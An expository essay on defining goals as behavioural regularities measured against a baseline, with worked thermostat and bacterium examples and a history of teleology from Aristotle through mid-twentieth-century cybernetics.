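# Goals as regularities in behaviour that the environment does not explain, and the teleological tradition behind the idea

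## What does it mean to say that a system has a goal?

A goal-directed system is one that tends to bring about a particular outcome in varied circumstances. Animals are the standard examples, but biologists describe embryos in much the same way, and engineers describe thermostats that way too. Philosophers have long disagreed about what this tendency consists of, and about whether a thing without a mind can literally have a goal. One answer is that a system has a goal when some feature of its behaviour stays the same, or keeps changing in the same direction, while its environment varies, and the environment alone would not have produced that regularity.

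A stone rolling down a hillside and a deer walking down it to drink may take the same path and stop at the same stream, but they behave differently when the surroundings change. If a fallen log lies across the slope, the stone stops against it and the deer walks round. If the only water is over the ridge, the stone still rolls down the near side, while the deer climbs. The slope and the stone's weight and shape explain everything the stone does, and any similar object would have done the same. The deer reaches water in every case, and the slope does not explain its movements in the same way.

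The *system* is the thing whose behaviour is under study, here the deer, and the *environment* is everything outside its boundary that can affect it. A *state* is a full description of the variables under study at one moment, such as the deer's position and how much water its body holds. A *perturbation* is a change that would move the system off course if nothing compensated for it. The log is an external perturbation, and sudden lameness would be an internal one. The *baseline* is what would have happened in the same environments if the system had been inert, random or absent. The living deer departs from its baseline because it reaches the water in one landscape after another, which a dead deer on the hillside would not do. The stone is already inert, so it does not depart from its baseline.

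Without a baseline, too many things would have goals. In *The Idea of Teleology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1992) criticised definitions under which any process counts as goal-directed if it persists towards an end point under varying conditions. Under such definitions, a river would have the goal of reaching the ocean. Mayr separated end points from goals. A rainstorm stops and hot iron cools to room temperature, so both have end points, but it makes no sense to ask what the stopping or the cooling is for. Mayr called such processes "teleomatic", meaning that they reach their ends automatically, through natural law.

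### Goals, functions and conscious purposes

*Teleology* is the explanation of something by the end it serves or is directed towards, and it covers functions as well as goals. In *Teleology* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Tugby distinguishes a system with a goal, which acts to bring about an end, from an item with a *function*, which contributes to the end of a system. A thermostat has the goal of holding a room at a set temperature, and the metal strip inside it, which bends as it warms, has the function of gauging the temperature. Tugby also describes how donkeys curl back the upper lip, which exposes an organ that senses pheromones in the air. Exposing the organ is a function of the lip, and we need not suppose that the lip is pursuing anything.

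On the behavioural view, a thing can have a function without having a goal. A knife's function is to cut, but it does nothing to bring cutting about, so it has no goal of its own. Tugby argues that an item has a function because it contributes to some system's goal. Rival theories tie functions to the history of natural selection, and they matter later for deciding which outcomes belong to a system.

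Mayr pointed out that the word "function" is ambiguous in biology. It can mean what a part physically does, as when a rabbit's legs move the rabbit, or the role that this movement plays in the rabbit's life, such as escaping a predator or reaching food. A physiologist can describe the movement without mentioning any goal, but it is harder to describe the role that way.

A goal also need not be a conscious purpose. Someone hurrying to catch a train can report their goal, a deer may have some awareness of what it is after, and a houseplant growing towards a window presumably has none. For this reason, Mayr avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" when describing animals and plants, and used "goal-directed" as a purely descriptive term. This is partly a decision about words, but it is sensible because it lets people agree that the plant reliably grows towards light before they settle what,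 if anything, it experiences.

### Final causes and why they became suspect

The classical source for explanation by ends is Aristotle, who distinguished four ways to explain why something is so. One can cite what a thing is made of, what form it has, what set it in motion, or what it is *for the sake of*, which is its final cause. Health is the final cause of an evening walk, and the adult animal is the final cause of the changes in a fertilised egg. Aristotle thought that living things have ends by nature, so an egg can have an end without deliberating or having been planned by a craftsman. He also thought that an explanation of their parts and growth would be incomplete without those ends.

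This kind of explanation came under suspicion in the seventeenth century, when Descartes and others set out to explain bodies, including living ones, by matter in motion. Robert Boyle, also a mechanist, still accepted ends but placed them in the mind of God, who had designed the mechanism. This tied ends in nature to a designer, and after 1859 Darwin's theory of natural selection offered an explanation of well-adapted organs that needed no designer. Around 1900 the embryologist Hans Driesch explained the development of embryos by a non-physical directing agency, and when biologists gave up such agencies, explanations by ends lost more credibility. Little of this refutes Aristotle, who had proposed neither a divine plan for the world nor a non-physical agency in the embryo. Tugby adds that one can believe in goals in nature without accepting the rest of Aristotle's metaphysics, and that many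 scientists still regard functional explanations as indispensable.

### Three worries about ends

Explaining behaviour by its ends raises a problem about timing, even without God or vital forces. Causes come before their effects, but the drinking comes after the walk. If the drinking explains the walk, a future event seems to cause a present one. Mayr answered that the goal of such behaviour lies in a program, not in the future. He defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The program is material and exists before the behaviour starts, so the cause comes before the effect, as usual.

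The end may also never occur. The deer may find that the stream has dried up, but it was still going there for water. Tugby uses this fact to answer the worry about backward causation. A knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and in that case there is no future cutting that could be the cause. Tugby infers that teleological statements are at least partly about what an item can do now.

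That seems right, but, as Tugby acknowledges, it means that something must connect the present behaviour with an outcome that does not exist. A defender of the behavioural view can appeal to what would have happened in other environments, since the deer would have drunk if the stream had been running. This reply is less convincing if the object of the search exists nowhere, as when someone hunts for a unicorn.

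The natural way to resolve both difficulties is to appeal to a mind. If the deer has some idea of water, that idea exists now and can cause the walk, even if the stream is dry. This is surely a large part of the truth about human plans. As a general account of goals, however, it implies that embryos, plants and thermostats either have no goals or have something like thoughts. In *Teleonomy*, the philosopher Boris Hennig (2011) traces the biologists' unease to this dilemma. They took explanation by ends to involve either an end state that causes the process leading to it, or an agent that represents the end state and acts on that representation. Scientific biology had no place for the first and, outside psychology, little place for the second.

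Engineering in the 1940s made the choice look less forced. Self-correcting machines use negative feedback, measuring their difference from a target and acting to reduce it. A present cause therefore steers the machine towards an end without the machine having to think. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, objects that the machine is a poor model for the organism, because an artefact gets its purpose from its maker or user, while an organism's activity is directed towards its own growth and survival. This objection concerns whose goal it is, and the machine's corrections still need no thought while they are happening.

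### Pittendrigh's new word

By the middle of the twentieth century, biologists could hardly describe behaviour without mentioning ends, but they were embarrassed to do so. Some would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought this scruple was mistaken. In a 1958 essay he proposed calling end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could recognise and describe the directedness without any commitment to "Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle". An efficient cause sets a thing in motion, and Pittendrigh was rejecting the idea that an end does this. Hennig notes that the label "Aristotelian" is unfair to Aristotle, who distinguished ends, or final causes, from efficient causes.

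In a later letter to Mayr, partly reproduced in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* on the website Information Philosopher, Pittendrigh explained that he had wanted a word for the "end-directedness of a perfectly respectable mechanistic system". He credited a paper by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow on purposeful machines with shaping his thinking. He also believed that biologists had confused the causes that produced a system in the past with the causes at work in it now. Reproduction, as the most general end of living things, is "in some sense" effective in bringing about natural selection, but it does not act from the future to cause an animal's present behaviour.

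Pittendrigh claimed to have invented the word "teleonomic", and most biologists have believed him. Hennig found it in work from about twenty years earlier by the psychologist Floyd Allport, who in 1937 recommended describing people "teleonomically". Allport distrusted explanations of conduct by inner traits, such as attributing aggressive acts to aggressiveness. He preferred to record what a person seemed, over many occasions, to be trying to do, and to leave the cause open. Both Allport and Pittendrigh wanted to describe behaviour by its ends without yet using those ends to explain it.

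Hennig illustrates the difference with a case adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A woman swings an axe, and in doing so she chops wood and makes firewood, all of which an onlooker can see. She may want the firewood for a fire, but she is not making a fire yet, so that end can help explain what she is doing but does not describe it. A teleonomic description, in the sense Hennig recommends, includes only the ends that are visible in the act.

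Mayr used "teleonomic" differently, for processes that owe their goal-directedness to a program. This gave a definite answer to the worry about future causes, but Hennig objects that it builds a particular explanation into the name of the thing to be explained. If a biologist later found end-directed behaviour that no program controlled, it would by definition not be teleonomic, so it could not count against the theory. Mayr himself granted that biologists infer the program from what its bearer does, so in practice they need some way to recognise goal-directed behaviour before they can credit anything with a program.

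According to *Goal attributions in biology*, the original point of Pittendrigh's term "teleonomy" was to mark off a kind of goal-directedness that was objective and scientifically important, and to separate it from discredited ideas such as evolution unfolding to a plan. That describes what biologists wanted but leaves open which systems qualify. Hennig's discussion shows how easily the term can apply too widely. Hennig accepts that every description of a process is teleonomic in a broad sense, since even saying that a vase is falling over describes it by a state it has not reached. If so, mentioning an end state cannot be what distinguishes the deer from the stone.

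### What a theory of goals has to settle

Much of the disagreement about goals comes from treating three questions as one. The first is when a system has a goal, and answering it requires a test that the deer passes and the stone fails. The second is which goal the system has. On an ordinary day the deer ends up at water, at the lowest point of the valley and in the shade of the willows, so a record of its walks is consistent with any of these being its goal. To tell them apart, someone would have to vary the surroundings further, for instance by putting a trough of water on a bare hilltop.

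Another question is whether citing the goal explains anything. If having the goal of reaching water just means reliably ending up at water, then "it went to the stream because its goal was water" can seem only to restate the habit. According to Tugby, the philosopher Ernest Nagel held that scientists may use the language of goals but could in principle replace it with talk of mechanisms. Tugby disagrees, and holds that at least some goal-directedness is a real and irreducible feature of the world that rests on the powers of things. Nahas also defends explanation by goals as a distinct kind, but only when the goals belong to an agent.

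A person could accept the behavioural test for whether a deer has a goal, and which goal it has, and still agree with Nagel about explanation. The deer's nerves, muscles and the history of its species might fully explain its behaviour. Knowing the goal would still help predict where the deer will go when a landslide has buried its usual path, whereas a list of its past routes would not.

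## How is a goal defined as a regularity that the environment does not explain?

To compare the deer and the stone, someone had to pick the landscapes, notice which feature of the deer's walks stayed the same across them, and judge what would have happened without a living deer. A precise definition therefore has to state a set of environments, a quantity that ends up in the same range or keeps moving in the same direction across them, and a baseline in which the quantity does neither.

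A *goal function* gives each state a number, such as the temperature of a room or the distance from a deer to the nearest water. The system need not calculate this number or have any access to it. An observer can propose any function of the states, but must then check whether the system's behaviour is regular with respect to it.

On this account, goals are either reachable or directional. A *reachable goal*, such as keeping a room between 19 and 21 degrees or saving £10,000 for a deposit, is attained once the goal function enters a stated range. A *directional goal*, such as getting richer, specifies only the direction in which the function should move, so no value completes it. "Reachable" and "directional" are not established terms, and the formal statement below is a reconstruction, though several authors have drawn similar distinctions under other names.

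### The formal statement

Let E be the set of environments and S₀ the set of states in which the system may start. Write g(t) for the value of the goal function at time t, and P for probability, since the same system in the same environment need not do exactly the same thing twice. Fix a range R, a settling time T, a later time H at which observation stops, and a small tolerance δ, say 0.05. The system has a reachable goal if, for every environment in E and every starting state in S₀,

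P[ g(t) lies in R for every t from T to H ] ≥ 1 − δ

and if the same probability for the baseline, averaged over the environments and starting states, is much lower.

The definition includes a settling time because a cold room takes a while to warm up. It includes a tolerance because a thermostat whose switch sticks one night in a hundred still has the goal of keeping the room warm. The baseline condition uses an average because the baseline will sometimes succeed by luck, as when an unheated room is at 20 degrees on a mild day. Any exact cut-off for "much lower" would be arbitrary, so it is probably best to treat the size of the gap as a matter of degree.

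If E contains only one environment, the regularity is not evidence of a goal, because any object that ends up somewhere will end up in the same place every time. The environments must differ in ways that would change the outcome if nothing compensated for them, and some should include a perturbation partway through. The system must also be able to reach the goal in each environment. A deer can't reach water in a landscape that has none, so its failure there is not evidence about whether it was seeking water.

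The requirement that g stay in the range causes a problem for the deer, since it drinks and then walks away. Engineers who program artificial agents distinguish achievement goals, which a system discards once it has achieved them, from maintenance goals, which it has to keep satisfying (Molina, 2026, *What Is an Intelligent System?*). An autonomous car's destination is an achievement goal, and a thermostat's range of acceptable temperatures is a maintenance goal. The definition already fits maintenance goals. It can also cover achievement goals if the state includes a record of what has happened, because "has delivered the passenger" stays true after the car has driven off. For the deer, a more natural solution is to choose a different function. Its distance from water rises and falls all day, but the amount of water in its body stays within narrow limits.

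For a directional goal, we need a tendency to rise. The system has one if, for some interval of time τ and for every environment in E,

P[ g(t + τ) > g(t) ] > P[ g(t + τ) < g(t) ]

so that g is more likely to have risen than to have fallen, while the baseline shows no such tendency across the same environments. A goal of reducing something fits the same formula with a minus sign in front of g. The inequality can only hold while g has room to rise, which becomes important if there is a highest possible value.

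The formula uses the probabilities that g will rise or fall. Requiring g to rise on average would be simpler, but the result would depend on the scale. Suppose g is now 10 and will next be 12 with probability 0.6 or 8 with probability 0.4. On average, g rises by 0.4. Now relabel the values so that 8 becomes 0, 10 stays at 10 and 12 becomes 11. The order is the same, but g now falls by 3.4 on average. The probabilities of rising and falling are still 0.6 and 0.4. A directional goal, as the formula defines it, therefore stays the same under any rescaling of g that preserves order, such as replacing a nutrient's concentration with its logarithm.

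The exact numbers matter even less for a reachable goal, which depends only on which states fall inside the range. Any function that picks out the same states will do, including one that is 1 inside the range and 0 outside. This helps make sense of why people usually describe reachable goals by naming a condition ("the room is warm") and directional goals by naming a quantity ("more food").

### A room at 20 degrees

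As an example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees Celsius controls the heater in a room. The baseline is the same room with the heater off, which stays 2 degrees warmer than the air outside. The numbers are invented but plausible.

| Outdoors | Room with the heater off | Room with the thermostat on | Warmth added by the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8 | 19.5 | 27.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| 10 | 12 | 20.2 | 8.2 |

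The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out each column is. It is about 66.7 for both the outdoor air and the unheated room, so the walls make the room slightly warmer but no steadier. With the thermostat on, the variance is about 0.087, almost 770 times smaller. If the range is 19 to 21 degrees, the room with the thermostat is within it in all three kinds of weather, and the unheated room is never within it.

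The last column shows what the thermostat contributes. The room temperature hardly changes because the heating varies widely to offset the weather. A heater with no thermostat that always adds 18 degrees would leave the room at 10, 20 and 30 degrees, which gives an average of 20 and a variance of 66.7 again. Someone who looked only at the average temperature over a winter would attribute the same goal to both heaters, even though the steady heater does nothing to keep the room at any particular temperature.

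Simple negative feedback can produce this regularity. *Epistemology*, a philosophical dialogue from Principia Cybernetica Web, a project that set out to build a philosophy on cybernetics, describes a "regulation scheme" in which the system lowers a variable when it is too high and raises it when it is too low. A household thermostat does half of this, since it can add heat but relies on the weather to remove it, so it fails in a heatwave. The behavioural definition does not mention any such mechanism, and a person who read a thermometer and switched the heater on and off by hand would produce the same regularity.

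The choice of range also affects the result. With a range of 19.9 to 20.1 degrees, the thermostat succeeds in only one of the three environments and does not qualify. With a range of −10 to 25, the unheated room also succeeds, so the baseline condition fails. Many ranges between these extremes work, and nothing in the data singles out one of them. I do not think this is a serious defect, because the ranges overlap around 20 degrees, but it means the data support "about 20" better than any exact figure.

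Widening E can show that the goal has limits. If it is −40 degrees outdoors, this heater might run all day and still leave the room at 8 degrees. It seems more sensible to say that the thermostat has the goal over the range of weather in which its heater is powerful enough than to say that it has no goal. Similarly, if an animal can find water only in woodland, finding water is its goal in woodland.

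Widening E can also change which quantity we take the goal to concern. Richard Kennaway, in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, takes a goal to be that certain *observations* have certain values, with the system varying its actions as necessary to bring this about. The thermostat's observation is the temperature at its sensor. In ordinary weather the sensor and the room are at the same temperature, but if someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the sensor stays at 20 degrees while the rest of the room cools to 14. The sensor's temperature is constant over a larger set of environments, so under the behavioural definition it is the better candidate for the thermostat's goal. The owner of the house would say that the thermostat was failing, because the owner judges it by what it is for rather than by what it does.

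### A bacterium in a gradient

A directional goal has no set point. Suppose a bacterium swims at 20 micrometres a second along a narrow channel in which a nutrient becomes more concentrated towards one end. It keeps reversing, swimming up the gradient for 1.2 seconds and then down it for 0.8. In each two-second cycle it goes 24 micrometres up and 16 back, a net gain of 8, so it drifts towards the richer end at 4 micrometres a second, or 240 a minute.

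At any given moment, the bacterium is heading up the gradient with probability 0.6 and down it with probability 0.4. Over a short interval, the concentration around it is therefore more likely to rise than to fall, and over a minute it is almost certain to rise. As a baseline, we can use a bacterium that swims just as fast but turns without regard to the nutrient. It spends equal time going each way, so on average it makes no net movement along the gradient.

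So far the evidence fits two goals equally well. If the rich end is on the right, the bacterium moves both towards more nutrient and towards the right. Reversing the gradient, so that the rich end is on the left, separates the two. A bacterium with the goal of moving right would still drift right. This one now spends its 1.2 seconds swimming left and drifts left at 4 micrometres a second, so the concentration around it rises exactly as before. Concentration therefore passes the test in both environments, but position passes in only one.

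The bacterium could do this just by delaying its next turn whenever the concentration was increasing, without knowing where the rich end is. It does not need a preferred concentration either. It drifts toward higher concentrations from both poor and fairly rich regions, so "more" describes its behaviour better than any particular amount.

E must exclude a uniform channel with no gradient, for the same reason that it excludes the landscape without water. The concentration in such a channel cannot rise, whatever the bacterium does.

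### What the baseline rules out

Without a baseline, far too many things would count as directional goals. Let g be the time since the experiment began. It rises with complete reliability in every environment and from every starting state, which even the bacterium does not achieve. But it rises just as reliably for a dead bacterium or an empty channel, so raising g is not a goal of the system. A system's age and the progress of Mayr's river towards the sea are ruled out as goals for the same reason.

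Other cases depend on which baseline we choose. The total distance the bacterium has swum also rises in every environment. Swimming further and further would count as a goal against an inert baseline, such as a dead bacterium, whose distance does not rise, but not against the random swimmer, which covers the same distance. Similarly, the reading on the thermostat's electricity meter rises in all weathers when the heater works and stays still when the heater is off, but it also rises if the heater switches on and off at random. The random baseline seems better in both cases because it keeps the system's activity and removes only the link between that activity and the circumstances.

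But a random baseline needs a time limit. A mouse wandering at random through a small maze will eventually find the cheese, so without a time limit no mouse can do better than chance. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* proposes a measure of how far a system's behaviour shows that it has a particular goal. For each environment, it scores the system by whether it reaches a goal state, then subtracts a number for the "triviality" of the goal. That number depends on how soon a system choosing its actions uniformly at random becomes likely to be in a goal state. The paper considers simply using the probability that the random system reaches a goal state, but finds that in many small, finite environments this gives the same extreme value regardless of the goal. The correction is still unfinished, since the paper acknowledges that it has no principled way yet to set one of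 its parameters. In the definition of a reachable goal, the settling time T and the requirement to stay in the range also help rule out success by chance, since a mouse wandering at random may find the cheese but will soon leave it.

Other authors have included something like a baseline without using the word. The roboticists Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, define a goal as a set of equivalent states of the world that an agent desires to achieve *as a result of its own action*. They say a sunny day cannot be a goal, because nothing the agent does will bring it about. The behavioural definition also excludes it, since the weather is the same whether the agent is there or not. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* (2001), Heylighen and Joslyn point out that a system with a goal resembles one in a stable equilibrium, as both return to the same state after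 a perturbation. They say the goal-directed system differs because it has to intervene actively, and its goal "would not be an equilibrium otherwise". Here the baseline is what would happen without that intervention, though it is less clear whether this is enough to deal with every passive equilibrium, such as a marble in a bowl.

We have to choose how the definition uses the comparison, as the bacterium shows. Suppose the liquid in the channel flows at 10 micrometres a second. If it flows towards the rich end, a dead bacterium drifts up the gradient at 10 and the live one moves up at 14. If it flows the other way, the dead one drifts down at 10 and the live one moves down at 6. In the second case, the concentration around the live bacterium falls, so it no longer meets the condition for a directional goal, even though it behaves exactly as it did in still water and still moves up the gradient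 at 4 micrometres a second relative to the dead one.

The stricter definition gives better results here than a weaker one that only requires g to end up higher than it would have under the baseline. The weaker definition would let the bacterium keep its goal in any current, but it would also give a parachute the goal of being high up, since a parachute leaves the parachutist higher at each moment than free fall would, and it would give a lid the goal of keeping water in a pan. Under the stricter definition, the bacterium has its goal only in currents that its own drift can overcome, which are those slower than 4 micrometres a second. This is the same kind of limit as the thermostat's at −40 degrees. The difference from the baseline can still be used to measure *how much* the bacterium achieves in a fast current.

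### How the two kinds of goal are related

A directional goal can turn into a reachable one if the goal function has a maximum. If the bacterium is in a dish where the nutrient is densest in the middle, it swims towards the middle and then stays nearby, because the concentration falls in every direction from there. From then on, the concentration around it no longer tends to rise but stays within a range near the maximum. An observer who arrived at this stage would describe a system with a reachable goal, while one who watched from the start might describe a system with a directional goal in a dish where the concentration could not rise much further.

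A maximum does not guarantee this. The bacterium may get stuck at a smaller peak. Even if it reaches the highest concentration, that may be 5 units in one dish and 3 in another. No single narrow range of concentrations would then fit both dishes, although "at least 90 per cent of the highest concentration in the dish" might. A reachable goal needs only a range, so g can approach a limit without ever reaching it. If g is 1 − 1/t, for example, it never equals 1, but it is at least 0.99 from t = 100 onwards.

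People, including engineers, also deliberately turn directional goals into reachable ones. Molina defines rational action as choosing whatever maximises some measure of performance, but notes that a system with incomplete information and limited computing power often cannot reach the maximum. In practice, the system aims for performance that is good enough. For a car, the goal of getting its passenger to the airport as fast as possible becomes the goal of getting there within forty minutes.

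Conversely, we can rewrite any reachable goal as a shrinking distance. Let d be the gap between g and the nearest edge of the range, and zero inside it. A room at 12 degrees with a range of 19 to 21 has a d of 7, which falls to zero as the room warms up. Minus d then looks like a directional goal function, but it stops rising once the system arrives, whereas the reachable goal also requires the system to stay. Minus d can also be misleading before the system arrives. The deer that walks round a fallen log briefly moves further from the stream, so the straight-line distance to water can grow while the deer is making good progress. To fix this, we would have to measure distance along the paths open to the deer, which would require knowing the landscape.

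Rolf and Asada took this kind of rewriting further. In robotics, the goal of a movement is often a position, and the robot's reward is minus the squared distance between that position and where its hand ends up, with a further penalty for the movement itself. Rolf and Asada argue that one can always work backwards, from a reward that mentions no target to a target that would account for it. For any function that assigns rewards to actions in different situations, one can describe each situation by a "latent" goal and each action by its outcome, so that the reward depends on the distance between the two. In one of their experiments, a reward for visually striking input, with no task attached, led to a description in which the objects to be reached were the goals and the system picked out its own hand. The result suggests that the distinction between the two kinds of goal depends partly on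 how the behaviour is described. Some of the distinction remains, however, because the formula keeps two further terms, one that depends only on the situation and one only on the action, so the distance need not account for the whole reward. The target also changes with the situation. A bacterium whose "target" is always a little further up the gradient still has no particular concentration at which it stops.

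A reachable goal can also produce steady change if the quantity under control is a rate. Heylighen and Joslyn note that if a goal concerns the rate of increase of something, or the distance to a moving target, as with a heat-seeking missile, then holding to the goal implies constant change. A car on cruise control is another example. The distance it has covered increases on every road, and would not have increased with the engine off, so "get further" looks like a directional goal. But on a downhill stretch the cruise control eases off the power, and there would be no reason for this if the goal were simply to get further. The speed stays constant at about 100 kilometres an hour, and the growing distance is a consequence. The same test would work on the bacterium. If it spent less time swimming up the gradient whenever a current was helping it, we would have to consider that its goal was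 a particular rate of improvement.

### Relatives of the definition

Heylighen and Joslyn come closest to the distinction between reachable and directional goals. They first define a goal as a single state, then allow it to be a set of acceptable states, such as human body temperatures between about 35 and 40 degrees. More generally still, they say, a goal can be a gradient or fitness function that ranks states, so the problem becomes continual improvement. The single state and the set correspond to reachable goals, and the gradient corresponds to a directional one. They do not say what would count as evidence for each.

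Molina similarly divides the goals that engineers give to autonomous systems into conditions on states, which include both achievement and maintenance goals, and preferences to optimise, such as keeping a journey short. A preference includes no test for whether the system has satisfied it. Preferences are like directional goals in that respect, but a preference ranks the options open at one time, while a directional goal concerns what happens over time. A car that takes the fastest route to work every morning satisfies its preference perfectly, but the journey may take 22 minutes every time, so nothing is rising or falling. To capture this case with a goal function, we would have to use the difference between the actual time and the shortest possible time, and keeping that difference near zero is a reachable goal.

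Much of the work on artificial agents concerns conditions alone. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, report that researchers model achievement goals more often than any other type, and their own work uses only that type. Their example is a program that plans the response to an earthquake. Its goal of running a hospital has a value of 25 and three conditions: medics are present, the hospital has water, and it has medicines. Its goal of organising a camp for survivors has a value of 18. These values are separate from the goal function, which also attaches numbers to goals. The 25 measures how much the hospital matters when the program compares plans, not how near the hospital is to opening. The goal function here is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 if they do not.

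Rolf and Asada would not accept directional goals as goals, at least in the narrow sense, because "improvement" does not specify a value to achieve, so there is no definite point at which the agent has succeeded. They draw on the dictionary, robotics and the psychology of goal-setting, where managers are advised to set specific and measurable goals. This is a fair account of how managers and roboticists use the word. But the bacterium's behaviour is regular across environments and adjusts to changes in them, and the baseline does not behave the same way. The behaviour lacks a definite end point, but otherwise it has every feature that led us to attribute a goal to the thermostat. If we withheld the word "goal", we would need another word for the same pattern, so it seems simpler to recognise two kinds of goal.

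Another way to define a goal mathematically is as an *attractor*, a state or set of states that a system moves into and does not leave. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, develops this idea to describe types of causation that the physicist George Ellis had set out in words. Butterfield groups a system's possible detailed states into a limited number of coarse ones, much as "about 20 degrees" covers countless arrangements of air molecules. One coarse state is the desired one, and a system can end up there by *conforming*, where every other state leads into the desired state, or by *culling*, where the desired state persists and every other state leads to a "rubbish" state.

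Butterfield then shows how repeated culling can look like conforming, using the example of a population in an unchanging environment. In each round, individuals in the desired state survive, and the rest disappear and are replaced by newcomers in randomly chosen states. After enough rounds, everyone is in the desired state. No individual has adjusted to anything, yet the population reaches the same end from many different starting points. On the behavioural definition, the population could have a reachable goal while none of its members did, so whether we find a goal can depend on where we draw the boundary of the system.

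In a further version, the individuals persist and their goals vary. Each has what Butterfield calls a goal-function, which takes the history of the individual and its environment and gives a desired state. (A "goal function", without the hyphen, gives a number instead.) An individual moves at random until it reaches its current goal, then stays there for ever. Goals that depend on circumstances in this way are common. For example, an animal's best coat may be white in snow and brown on bare earth, so the best colour is not constant. The behavioural definition can handle such cases if the goal function takes in the environment as well as the system, because the match between the coat and the ground is constant.

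Butterfield's definition differs from the behavioural definition in two important ways. First, he assumes that an individual stays at its goal once it arrives, whereas keeping the room at the goal temperature is what a thermostat achieves, because the room would start cooling at once if the heating stopped. He acknowledges this simplification, saying that the behaviour of a system which moves at random and then sticks does not deserve to be called control, feedback or learning. He adds that his framework could include rules for reducing the difference from a goal, though this would require more notation. Second, an attractor has no baseline. The mathematics is the same whether a state attracts a system because of what the system does or because everything in that environment ends up there.

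All these definitions take the states as given and then use a set, a ranking or a function to pick out the goal among them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) questions that order. Most computational models of purposeful behaviour have one component that describes the world and another that evaluates it, but the paper proposes that both emerge together from an agent's goal. Drawing on Buddhist epistemology, it defines "telic" states by grouping together patterns of experience that are equivalent with respect to the goal. A stream and a pond might belong to the same state for a thirsty deer but might not for a deer fleeing a wolf. If that is right, an observer who has fixed the list of variables in advance may miss a regularity that would be obvious in the animal's own terms. The deer's distance from the *stream* is irregular across landscapes, and only someone who already suspected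 that the deer was seeking water would have thought to measure its distance from the nearest water of any kind.

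## What did cybernetics mean by a teleological mechanism?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that was central to the founding of the field. In that essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to define purpose by what an object does, regardless of what it is made of.

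### The classification of 1943

Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, and his co-authors looked only at an object's outputs (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its inputs (the outside events that change it). They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. They admitted that this covers almost everything, so they divided behaviour into kinds.

Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside. A thrown stone is passive and, more surprisingly, so is a soaring bird, which steers using energy from the air around it. Only active behaviour can count as purposeful, so the definition excludes a vulture gliding in search of food. That looks like a mistake, and it suggests that purpose does not depend on where the energy comes from.

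Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. The goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful, but a roulette wheel and a clock are not. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement has no final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague, but they kept the concept because they took human purpose to be a physiological fact. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses to drink, and the right muscles contract in the right order without any further choice.

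Purposeful behaviour divides again by whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake striking at a frog probably gets no such signals, because the strike ends before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. The torpedo gets them continuously. An observer could tell the two apart from outside by moving the target once the action has begun, since the torpedo would turn and the snake would miss. On the behavioural definition, the snake has the goal of reaching the frog across many starting positions, but not across environments where the frog jumps mid-strike.

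The essay is less clear about the snake. It also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal is necessary at some time. The snake's class, purposeful behaviour without feedback, would then be empty, unless seeing the frog before the strike does not count as feedback.

Feedback can also make a machine miss its goal. If a machine chasing a moving light turns too sharply, it overshoots, turns back even more sharply, and ends up missing the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. These patients show no obvious trouble at rest, but when one lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in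 purposeful movement, though this was a guess based on the likeness between the patient and the machine.

The last division separates behaviour that follows a target from behaviour that anticipates it. An amoeba heads for the source it is reacting to. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, because scent gives it information only about space, not time. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction because the cat extrapolates one path. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes second-order prediction, because the thrower also has to foresee the path of the stone.

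### Why they kept the word

Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They knew the word was in disrepute and blamed this on the worry about backward causation. They thought it unfortunate that scientists had stopped studying purpose when they dropped the idea of future causes. The narrower meaning avoids the worry because a target-seeking torpedo, for example, is steered only by its present error, and a teleological system can be entirely deterministic. The definition excludes systems such as clocks, whose errors do not correct their behaviour.

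This is more precise than "may be interpreted as directed to a goal", but it still depends on interpretation. The error is the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". An observer has to decide which final state is the purpose before saying the error controls anything, and the essay gives no procedure for deciding.

### The New York conference of 1946

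People from very different fields soon took up the word "teleological". In March 1946, the Macy conferences opened in New York with a session on feedback in biological and social systems. The American Society for Cybernetics' *A Summary Account of Macy Conference Attendees and Activities* lists Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow among those present, alongside the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. New York also hosted a conference on "teleological mechanisms" that year, and *Teleological mechanisms* (Frank, 1948) contains its papers.

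The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch summed up the discussion. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, by McCulloch and Pitts, reports that the conference participants had asked what gives a machine an end and what determines which end it has. Their answer to the first question was activity in closed circuits, in which a change triggers a signal that returns and opposes the change. Their answer to the second was that the end must be something the machine can compute from the differences it can detect. For instance, a machine whose only sensor responds to light could seek brightness but not warmth.

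McCulloch added that information travels around such a circuit and that the energy in it is irrelevant. On this view, it would not matter that the soaring vulture gets its energy from the wind.

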